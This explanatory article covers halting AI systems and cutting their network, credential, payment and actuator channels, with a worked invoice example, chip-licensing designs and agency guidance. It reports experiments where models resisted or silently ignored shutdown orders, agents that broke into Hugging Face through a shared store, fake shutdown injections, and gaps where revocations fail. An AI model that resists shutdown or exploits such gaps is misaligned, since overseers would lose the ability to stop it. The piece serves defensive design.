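# Stopping an AI System's Computation or Cutting Off Its Means of Action

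## How an AI model's output becomes an action

There are two ways to stop an AI system. A halt ends the computation that produces the system's decisions, for example by shutting down its servers. A cut leaves the computation running but takes away something the system needs in order to affect the world, such as a network link, a password, a payment account or control of a machine. Public debate usually groups both under the phrase "kill switch". A September 2026 USA Today explainer described the phrase as a catch-all for any guardrail that could keep AI agents from unwanted action. A halt and a cut leave different things untouched, and identifying them requires knowing the parts of an AI system.

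### The parts

The central part of an AI system is a model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds models, defines a model as a learned function that takes in a context (text, perhaps images or video) and produces an output. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The weights are data, so people can copy them and run the model again from a copy after a halt.

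Inference has to happen on some machine. A hosted model runs in a data centre, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a large collection of networked, high-power servers for remote computation. Customers send input over the internet and get output back, while the provider keeps the weights. A local model runs on hardware that the user controls and requires a copy of the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can reverse an open release.

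Local models trail the best hosted ones by a fairly small margin. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers more often tune small open models to particular benchmarks. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. A local model that has no network connection at the time is an offline model, though being offline does not necessarily make it harmless.

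A model by itself turns one input into one output. To make it carry out tasks, a developer wraps it in ordinary software, the agent program. Engineers mostly call this a harness, sometimes a scaffold, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no single definition. The program's core is a loop that passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action the output requests, adds the result to the context and repeats. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. The smallest harnesses have 20 to 30 lines of code, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today. The harness also determines which tools the model may call and when execution may stop, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* points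 out, so much of the power to interrupt an agent lies there.

A tool is an operation that the program makes available to the model, such as searching the web, writing a file or sending an email. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives the example of issuing a refund for a lost order. Tools that reach outside services generally need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a program use an account. The service recognises the credential but cannot identify who or what is using it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with a procurement agent that has broad access to a company's financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit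 logs look legitimate because every entry carries the agent's identity.

Some tools operate an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical movement or force, such as a motor or a valve. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) considers a household example, in which an agent controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. Network links, credentials, payment accounts and actuators are all channels, meaning paths by which a system's output changes something outside the computation. A person who reads the output and acts on it is also a channel.

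### Paying an invoice

In a hypothetical example, a joinery workshop uses an agent to handle its bills, and a timber supplier emails an invoice for €1,840. The model runs on a provider's servers, and the agent program runs on a computer in the workshop's office.

1. At 10:00 the program sends the model the text of the invoice, the workshop's standing instructions and a list of tools. One tool on the list makes bank payments and has fields for payee, account number and amount.
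2. The model runs. Its output is a request to use the payment tool, with the three fields filled in. This is a short piece of structured text, and no money has moved.
3. The program reads the request, checks it against the workshop's rules (payments under €2,000 need no human approval), attaches the workshop's bank token and sends the order to the bank.
4. The bank's computers verify the token, put the payment in the queue for the 16:00 run and return a confirmation.
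5. The program passes the confirmation to the model. The next output is a closing message with no tool request in it, so the loop ends.
6. At 16:00 the bank's computers move the money.

The model took part only in steps 2 and 5, and both times it produced text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request and other code runs the operation. The model ordinarily receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the tool's code. The bank token can therefore stay in the workshop's program without passing through the model.

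Perez builds his legal analysis on this distinction. He writes that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account. He applies this to the experiments in which models produced output aimed at avoiding their own shutdown, arguing that such output has no effect until a program executes it. Because that program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection work on it whatever the model produces.

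Perez's claim that output becomes action "only through the program that runs it" seems right for tool requests but is too strong as a general statement. The program is often several programs, as Perez notes in passing, and they may belong to different firms. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, in an internal loop that can make several searches before the customer's software receives anything. A payment rule in the workshop's program would not affect those calls. People can also act directly on what a model writes. If the model had only written "please pay this today" and the workshop's bookkeeper had obeyed, the money would have moved without any program executing anything. Perez himself counts harms from text alone, citing wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT.

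### One test for halt and cut

A stop is a halt if a given computation's next step no longer happens, and a cut if the next step still happens but some channel for the output is gone. The distinction does not depend on how drastic the intervention looks or whether any harm followed.

In the invoice example the two come apart in both directions. Suppose the owner distrusts the invoice and revokes the bank token at 09:59. Steps 1 and 2 go ahead as before. At step 3 the program sends the order, the bank refuses it, and the program returns the error to the model, which may well produce a second request, or a request to use some other tool. This can go on all afternoon. Inference continues, each output amounts to a decision to pay, and the supplier gets nothing. (The bank has to check the token afresh for every payment. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of systems that check permissions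 once, at start-up, so that an outdated approval goes on working.)

Now suppose the owner changes her mind at 14:00, after the bank has queued the payment. She switches off the office computer, and the provider happens to shut down the model for every customer in the same minute. No part of the agent is computing any more, but the bank still pays the supplier at 16:00. The payment is a residual effect, a consequence that continues after a stop because it was already under way. Nothing done to the model or the program can cancel it, so the owner would have to call the bank.

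A third case falls between those two. If the provider stops the model just after step 2, inference is over, but the request has already reached the office, and the program, which is still running, pays the invoice. More than one request may be waiting, since a single response can contain several tool calls and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does. A report that the AI was stopped is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which computation stopped and when.

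Containment is a broader term than stopping a system's computation or cutting off its means of action. It means preventing a system from acting or spreading without necessarily ending its computation, and much of it is done in advance by never opening a channel for the system to act through. In Perez's reading, the safeguards against a misaligned model in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rely on isolated software environments and restricted permissions to deny the model output channels while it keeps computing.

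### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agentic system, and he calls an interruption at any of them a halt. The last column of the table below applies the narrower test instead. "Deployer" means the firm that puts the agent to use.

| Site | What an interruption achieves | Where it falls short | Who typically controls it | Halt or cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
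| 1. The model | Ends further output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider | Halt of inference |
| 2. Interfaces to tools and services | Removes access to a tool | The program may retry, substitute or reroute | Deployer | Cut |
| 3. The program's server | Shuts down the agent program | Someone can start the program again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator | Halt of the program |
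| 4. The model's servers | Ends the model's answers to requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls issued | Model provider | Halt of inference |
| 5. The compute hardware | Withholds access to processors | Export controls govern buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator | Halt, if the control stops a working chip |
| 6. The power supply | Removes electricity | Outside effects remain, and logs may be corrupt | Utility or data centre | Halt of whatever computes on that supply |

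Of the six sites, only site 2 is a cut, but it can involve many separate cuts because it includes every tool, account and connection an agent has. All the conventional measures that Perez recommends against the program belong there, since they target its credential, account and connection. At site 5, the classification depends on the control. A ban on selling chips is neither a halt nor a cut, because it does not affect chips already running. Some researchers have proposed processors that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing an authorisation. Refusing to renew it would be a halt.

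Everyday language is misleading at site 6. "Cutting the power" to a data centre is a halt, because it stops the computation there. Unplugging the overheating oven also removes electricity, but it is a cut, because the agent that controls the oven runs elsewhere and keeps computing.

Sites 1 and 4 have a weakness when the test is applied to the whole agent. Different firms commonly run the program and the model, so the program can replace a model that stops. Nguyen compared the model to an actor, who can be replaced by an understudy, and the harness to the stage and script. He told USA Today that a program that loses its connection to OpenAI's model can switch to Anthropic's, and after that to a private cloud model or a Chinese one. The agent then still takes its next step, even though the first model has stopped. According to Nguyen, turning off such an agent means shutting down the harness,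 which is site 3. But the harness is a few dozen lines of code and is easy to start again on another machine.

Whether an intervention is a halt or a cut also depends on whether the model is hosted or local. Suppose the workshop's owner unplugs the office router at 10:00, before the program has sent anything. The program keeps running but can reach neither the bank nor the model. This is a cut for the program but a halt for this agent's inference, because the input never reaches the data centre, although the same model continues to serve everyone else. If the model runs locally on the office computer, unplugging the router is only a cut, because the model still reads the invoice, emits the payment request, receives an error and continues.

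Perez does not claim that his list is complete, and he adds another site himself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components that OpenAI intended them to read but not change. Blocking that store would have been an unusual kind of cut, because every agent would have kept computing but without receiving messages from the others.

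## Stopping the computation

A halt can close one program on one computer or stop every chip of a given design, wherever it is. Wider halts stop more computation unrelated to the agent, and fewer people can order them.

### From one program to a whole data centre

The narrowest way to stop the computation is to end a process, which is one running instance of a program. Anyone who administers the machine can do this. If the workshop's owner closes the agent program on the office computer, the processor stops executing that program's instructions, but other programs keep running. The computer stays on, and the program's file stays on the disk. The hosted model gets no further input from this agent, so the agent's inference ends as well. Some operators also run a watchdog, a small program that restarts other programs when they stop. In that case, the owner has to end the watchdog too.

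Companies now sell this kind of halt as a product. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also cuts off the agent's means of action by blocking its credentials. MuleSoft claims the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

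The owner could instead leave the program running and break its link to the model, for instance with a firewall rule that blocks the provider's address. The provider can also break the link by refusing the workshop's requests. As with the unplugged router, this is a cut for the agent program and a halt for this agent's inference, although all the machines keep running.

If the link breaks while the model is partway through an answer, the provider's server may well finish the answer even though it can't deliver it. In that case, computation continues without a channel until the answer is complete, and the halt begins one step later. Web searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers might likewise continue until their loop ends.

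If the model runs locally on the office computer, the firewall rule does not stop its computation. Unlike unplugging the router, the rule also does not block access to the bank, so the agent pays the invoice as usual.

Only the provider can withdraw a hosted model altogether. Its servers stop accepting requests for the model, which halts inference for every customer at once, whatever program they use, and frees the chips for other work. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users after a government order. According to Perez, Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. A withdrawal leaves the weights in storage, so the provider can restore the model without retraining it.

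Powering down servers stops all computation on them. The data-centre operator or the utility that supplies the building can cut the power. Anything in working memory is lost, including any half-finished answer, but the disks keep their contents. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping the computation in one building could be "trivially easy". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise call it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that runs only in data centres.

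Both judgements depend on knowing which building to switch off. Barnett and colleagues treat finding the hardware as a separate task, for example by tracing an internet address, and warn that it could be effectively impossible. A powerful system may also run across many computers, so that, according to Axios, unplugging any one of them would not stop it.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Every halt described so far requires someone to reach a particular machine, network or building. Chip licensing is meant to avoid this. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check for a licence key, much like a software product key, that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the key had lapsed, the module would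 block the chip from operating.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs an off-switch meant to withstand skilled attackers. He explains that the chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and without an internet connection. His design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps a counter called the usage allowance.

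1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the block's part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
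5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block's part of the chip stops again.

Each licence fits only one random number, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. Each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them.

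Stopping chips by withholding licences is slow. If a chip has an allowance of *A* operations and performs *r* per second, it keeps running for *A*/*r* seconds after the authoriser issues its last licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate users. A regulator trying to halt a rogue system might therefore wait two days or more for the chips to stop.

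Losing power shortens the wait because it resets the chip's allowance to zero. A chip of Petrie's design then stays idle until the authoriser issues a new licence, whereas anyone who can switch off an ordinary server can usually switch it on again. His earlier design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), lacks this property. When that chip starts up, it looks for an unused licence in permanent memory, which ideally holds several to avoid needless interruptions. A chip with stored licences could therefore resume computing minutes after a power cut.

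Some proposals do not always stop the computation. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose licence has expired either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity delays each step of the computation but does not halt it.

Chip licences would work even on an offline model, which no network measure can reach. But they would work only on chips built or updated to require them. CNAS intends them for data-centre chips, with limited mechanisms on consumer chips only if those come under export controls, so a local model on a home gaming card would keep running. The licensing keys are also a weak point. Petrie notes that anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips.

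Assessments differ on how close hardware-enabled controls are to working. CNAS wrote in 2024 that much of the required functionality was already common on commercial chips, and that leading firms could add adequate security in 18 months to four years. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues put these controls in their lowest category of readiness, for technologies that lack even functional prototypes or have important aspects still undefined. The two assessments differ less than they seem to. The components exist, but CNAS itself noted that commercial versions are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

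### What a halt leaves behind

None of these measures destroys the weights, and the agent's saved state usually survives too. The saved state is the record of the task so far, including the instructions, the model's earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls.

A model can take over another model's work from a saved record alone. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test shutdown behaviour. It cuts off recordings of agents working on software at chosen points and gives the truncated record to a model, which responds as if it were in the middle of the job. One set of recordings came from real developers' sessions, and seven models each continued from the same ones.

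This makes it quite realistic for one model to replace another, as Thinh Nguyen described to USA Today. The program sends the saved record to a second provider and continues. It needs an account there and a way to pay, so cutting off its credentials can prevent the switch even though halting the first model cannot.

Nguyen goes further and argues that a model without a harness has no personality and so cannot be rogue. Results from Biyani and colleagues suggest that the model does contribute something of its own. On the developers' sessions, they changed the model but kept the harness, recordings and shutdown requests the same. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to stop in 6.1% of tests, while four other models never failed. A substitute model might therefore not continue the behaviour that prompted the halt. But if that behaviour is an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, any competent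 model will do it.

Other copies of the same model also keep running, and in principle an agent could make new ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this with simplified self-replication tasks, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI cautioned in its report that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain and keep access to new computers. It also reported no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously.

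An agent's actions can continue to have effects after its computation stops. The agent may have scheduled a job on another computer, sent instructions to a supplier or asked a colleague to ship an order, all of which can go ahead without it. A scheduled job can even restart the agent program the next morning.

The invoice from the timber supplier shows how much depends on timing and on which computation stops.

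| When the halt comes | If only the model stops | If only the agent program stops |
|---|---|---|
| 09:59, before the program sends the invoice to the model | No payment, unless the program calls another model | No payment; the invoice waits in the inbox |
| Just after the model's request reaches the office | The program sends the order and the bank pays | No payment, unless the program saved the request and acts on it after a restart |
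| After the order leaves, before the bank's confirmation arrives | The bank pays at 16:00 | The bank pays at 16:00, but the workshop's records show no payment |
| 14:00, with the payment in the queue | The bank pays at 16:00 | The bank pays at 16:00 |

The worst moment to stop the program is probably the few seconds between the payment order and its confirmation. When the owner restarts it the next day, the saved record still lists the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. She would then have paid €3,680 instead of the €1,840 she was trying to stop. A well-designed program would check with the bank before repeating an order, but the owner cannot assume that hers does. Even the halt at 09:59 only postpones the payment unless she deals with the invoice, because the agent will find it in the inbox and pay it as soon as it runs again.

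### Why a halt should not need the model's cooperation

A gentler way to stop an agent is to send the model a message telling it to stop. This takes little effort and allows the agent to finish cleanly, perhaps by saving its work or cancelling an order. But the message is just another input, so whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.

The best-known experiment on whether models resist being shut down is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and had to run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted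 a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Perez gives a maximum resistance rate of 97%, puts the number of trials at over 100,000, and describes the behaviour as sabotage of the shutdown mechanism.

Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance, though not in every case. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most models more likely to resist, contrary to what a developer would expect.

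Thorstad doubts that this is much evidence of catastrophic risk. The experiment covered a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and once the models had clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which told three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared, and it also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out to make way for a more capable system. If the models had been protecting themselves, that message should have increased resistance, so confusion about conflicting instructions seems the more likely explanation.

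However, for someone who needs to stop an agent, why agents resist matters less than how often they do. If an operator messages 1,000 agents and 2% resist, 20 keep running. The models in Schlatter's experiment could also access the script with their commands. This kind of resistance doesn't prevent an administrator from ending the process from another machine or switching off the power.

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 and found that they failed to stop much less often, at least under favourable conditions. They inserted shutdown requests, in six different wordings, into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 1.4% on the developers' sessions and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench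 2, a set of command-line tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Of the failures on developers' sessions, 60.8% came after the model had verified the request's signature. Some models treated an order to stop as a reason to hurry. When Kimi K3 was warned that its text budget was nearly used up and told to terminate, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

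Without the signature check, failures on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. Across both sets of benchmark tasks, about three-quarters of the failures were silent, meaning that the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator watching for refusals would have missed them.

Models can also stop when they should not. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. Again, the requests had no signature to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes and Grok 4.6 for 15. Qwen ignored them all, and it was also the hardest model to stop with a real request on those tasks. Perez reports that, outside the laboratory, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match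 the owner's.

Biyani and colleagues used only software tasks in their tests and did not examine whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown request from being sent. They also point out that a reply of "terminate" does not show that any process has permanently ended. A program has to act on the reply by shutting down, and it could shut down without asking the model.

Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. This depends partly on permissions. If an agent program has administrator rights on the machine that holds its off switch, one command from the model may be enough to remove the switch. The off switch therefore belongs on another machine, under an account the agent cannot use.

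OpenAI's new emergency procedure, as Axios describes it, only partly meets that standard. A separate AI system monitors the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The pause doesn't require the agent's agreement, but the alarm depends on reasoning that the agent's own model writes. If that reasoning shows no sign of the danger, staff may not learn that they need to halt the agent.

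## Cutting networks, credentials, payments and actuators

Someone can cut off an AI system's means of action without controlling the model, the agent program or the machine they run on. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment without knowing that an AI system requested it. But each cut closes only one channel, and the system can keep using the others. People who act on the system's output are also a channel, and the technical measures for networks, credentials, payment accounts and actuators do not apply to them.

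### Networks

A network cut stops data passing between a machine and other machines. The computer's administrator can block connections by changing the rules of its firewall, which filters network traffic. The owner of the building's network can switch off the router, a cloud company can use a control panel to isolate a rented machine, and an internet provider can disconnect a customer.

A firewall can block only listed destinations, or it can block every connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. An allowlist suits agents better, because nobody can list in advance every address an agent might try. The joinery workshop's agent program needs to reach only the model provider, the mail server and the bank. Suppose an email arrives with hidden instructions to upload the customer list to an unfamiliar website. The upload fails because the site isn't on the allowlist. A forged invoice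 would still get paid, because the payment order goes to the bank, which is on the list.

In interim advice on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, recommended denying connections by default, in response to several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorized actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which local and network resources the agent can communicate with. Where an allowlist of permitted connections is too crude, the NCSC suggests a proxy, an intermediate server that handles the agent's traffic and can hold unusual communications until a person approves them. A proxy that could read the workshop's payment orders might hold any order to a new payee and so catch the forged invoice.

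The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network access with a locally hosted model. A similar scale for hardware runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. The agency considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust choice for particularly high-risk activities.

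The highest network level makes it harder to stop the agent's inference, because the model runs on site and cutting an external link would not halt it. Someone has to stop the model's own machine or break an internal link. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises running the agent program and the inference service separately where possible. That separation would give the operator an internal link to break.

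The agency says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that this may take more than stopping the AI process. It recommends controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the model. An operator probably needs these controls as well as a way to stop the process, since a watchdog program can restart it and other agents may be working on the same task. Staff also need the authority to use these controls. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx as saying that someone has to be able to stop an agent "without a meeting".

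A new firewall rule does not always end existing connections. Many firewalls check a connection when it opens and then pass its traffic until it closes, so an upload that began at 09:58 may finish despite a block at 09:59. The operator also has to drop the open connections or unplug the network cable. Unplugging the cable is not enough if the machine also has Wi-Fi or a mobile modem.

An agent can also use a permitted destination as a relay, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did with the component store. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, and it advises several layers of isolation with regular checks. Many users probably have no working layer at all. The security company Sophos found in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that most agent programs come with some kind of sandbox, but it is often off until the user enables it.

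An organisation can block agents from its own systems if it can tell which traffic comes from them. The NCSC therefore encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agent channels", which would keep agents' traffic to an online service separate from all other traffic. A travel site under attack from agents could then close the agent channel and keep serving human customers.

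### Credentials

Revoking a credential blocks access to a service from every machine, so it works even when nobody knows where the agent program is running. Isolating a machine cuts off only that machine's access, though it does so for all services at once. Either the account's administrator or the service itself can revoke a credential. There may be many things to revoke, and the NCSC lists API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (permission to act in a user's account), SSH keys (used to log in to remote machines) and sessions that are already logged in.

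How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks its tokens. In one common design, the token is a random string, and the service looks it up in the issuer's records each time a program presents it. Once the issuer deletes the record, the next request fails. The bank in the invoice example works this way.

In another common design, the token is a signed statement of who holds it, what the holder may do and when it expires. The service verifies the signature without contacting the issuer. This check is faster and works even when the issuer's computers are down, but it does not show whether the token has been revoked.

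Suppose the workshop's bank uses signed tokens that last an hour and issued the current one at 09:45. The owner revokes the agent's access at 09:59. The agent still pays the invoice at 10:00 and can keep paying until 10:45, when the token expires and the bank declines to issue another. In general, a token with lifetime *L*, revoked at time *t* after issue, works for a further *L* − *t*. With five-minute tokens, the revocation would have taken effect within five minutes. A service can also keep a list of revoked tokens, but it must then check the list at every request, which gives up part of the advantage of signing.

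The outdated approvals that the Australian Signals Directorate warns about can also stop a revocation from working. In one of its scenarios, a company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Withdrawing the component's permission in a central database would not help much if the agent never checked the database again.

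To close such gaps, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action, and a central system that checks authorisation for each request. These measures make revocation nearly immediate, but they also make every action depend on the central system.

Revocation can also leave an agent with access. Removing an SSH key from a server stops new logins with that key but usually leaves open sessions running. An agent with administrator rights could have created a second key or a new user account, and either would still work after the first key was removed. The agencies propose keeping a registry of authorised agents and keys, having services refuse any key that is not on it, and banning agents from changing their own privileges.

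The NCSC also suggests that a proxy add the credential to each outgoing request, so that the agent never has a copy to keep or pass on. The operator can then cut off access in one place. But any program that can reach the proxy may be able to use the credential through it, so the proxy needs to check who is sending each request.

If the workshop's agent shares the bookkeeper's login, revoking that login also locks out the bookkeeper, so the owner may hesitate to do it. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, which would let the owner cut off the agent's access without locking out the bookkeeper.

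### Payments

When a program pays by card, the bank that issued the card receives a request and approves or declines it within seconds. Blocking the card makes the bank decline new requests, but purchases it has already approved normally still go through. Issuing a replacement card can accidentally undo the block, because card networks offer services that send the new card details to merchants who had stored the old ones.

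Freezing a bank account can stop a payment that is already queued, which revoking a token can't do. In the invoice example, the bank could still hold the payment at 14:00, when revoking the token would no longer help. An instant transfer typically arrives within seconds, leaving no time to hold it, and the owner has to ask for the money back.

Some cryptocurrencies also have an issuer that can freeze them. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can block an address on the ledger that records who holds the tokens. This leaves the tokens at the address but stops the holder from moving them. To use this against an agent, the issuer has to find the agent's address and block it before the agent exchanges the tokens for something else.

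Bitcoin and ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them the way Circle can freeze its tokens. Anyone with an address's private key, a secret number, can sign a transfer from that address. Thousands of independently run computers maintain the ledger. Some operators may refuse to process a transfer, but it goes through once others accept it.

Exchanges can refuse to convert an agent's cryptocurrency into dollars, and sellers can refuse to accept it. If the private key is on a machine the owner controls, she can use the key to move the coins to her own address. Deleting the agent's copy of the key is less reliable because there may be another copy. Disconnecting the agent's machine prevents it from sending new transfers, but anyone who already has a signed transfer can still submit it.

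For an agent that rents its computers, a payment cut can become a delayed halt. In an invented case, an agent and an open-weight model run on 8 rented processors that cost $3 an hour each, and the account holds $6,000 of prepaid credit. At noon on 1 March the owner blocks every means of adding money. With a balance *B*, *n* processors and an hourly price *p*, the remaining time is

*T* = *B* / (*n* × *p*) = 6,000 / (8 × 3) = 250 hours.

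The processors therefore run until 22:00 on 11 March, when the credit runs out and the cloud company switches them off. Until then, the payment block only prevents the agent from making payments, and it can still use its other channels.

The block limits computing to 2,000 processor-hours in this case, but does not fix the date when the computing stops. If the agent program gave up seven of the eight processors and the model could run on the remaining one, the credit would last about 83 days. Customers who pay after use have no balance to run out, so their computing stops when the cloud company suspends the account for non-payment, perhaps weeks later. If the agent can earn money or use an account the owner has overlooked, the computing may never stop. Asking the cloud company to shut down the machines would be much quicker than waiting for the money to run out.

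Cutting off payments does not stop a locally owned machine, because nobody charges for it by the hour and its electricity is part of the building's ordinary bill. If the machine's agent calls a hosted model, though, the provider may stop answering when the agent's credit runs out.

### Actuators

Engineers knew how to cut off actuators long before anyone connected them to AI agents. Two international standards cover most industrial machines. ISO 13850 specifies how an emergency stop must work, and IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

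| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power | Still available | No |

Suppose the workshop has a computer-controlled cutting machine. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from its motors, but a heavy cutting head may keep spinning for a while unless it has a mechanical brake. A category 1 stop can bring the head to rest sooner by using the motors to slow it before removing their power. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered so they can hold their position, which is useful for a pause between cuts. It is unsuitable for an emergency because a faulty command could set the machine moving again.

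All three definitions concern power to the actuators, and none requires the controller to stop computing. In categories 1 and 2, some control electronics must keep working to manage the braking. Even in category 0, many modern motor drives only cut the energy that turns the motor, while their own electronics stay on. An industrial emergency stop therefore normally cuts off the machine's means of action rather than stopping the computation. If an agent is operating the cutting machine when someone presses the emergency stop button, the agent may receive a fault message and send more commands, but the motors will not turn.

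ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override all other functions of the machine, so no command from the agent should be able to cancel it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow a separate command to restart it. If the agent can send that command and has been sending it repeatedly, the machine might move as soon as someone releases the button. Requiring a person to press a physical start button would prevent this.

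Unlike the other three cuts, an emergency stop needs no account, password or technical knowledge. In Perez's example of the overheating oven, the child at home could not have logged in to the agent's account, but a large stop button might have helped. This simplicity also helps with machines that carry their own model. However, someone has to be close enough to press the button, which is a problem for unattended equipment.

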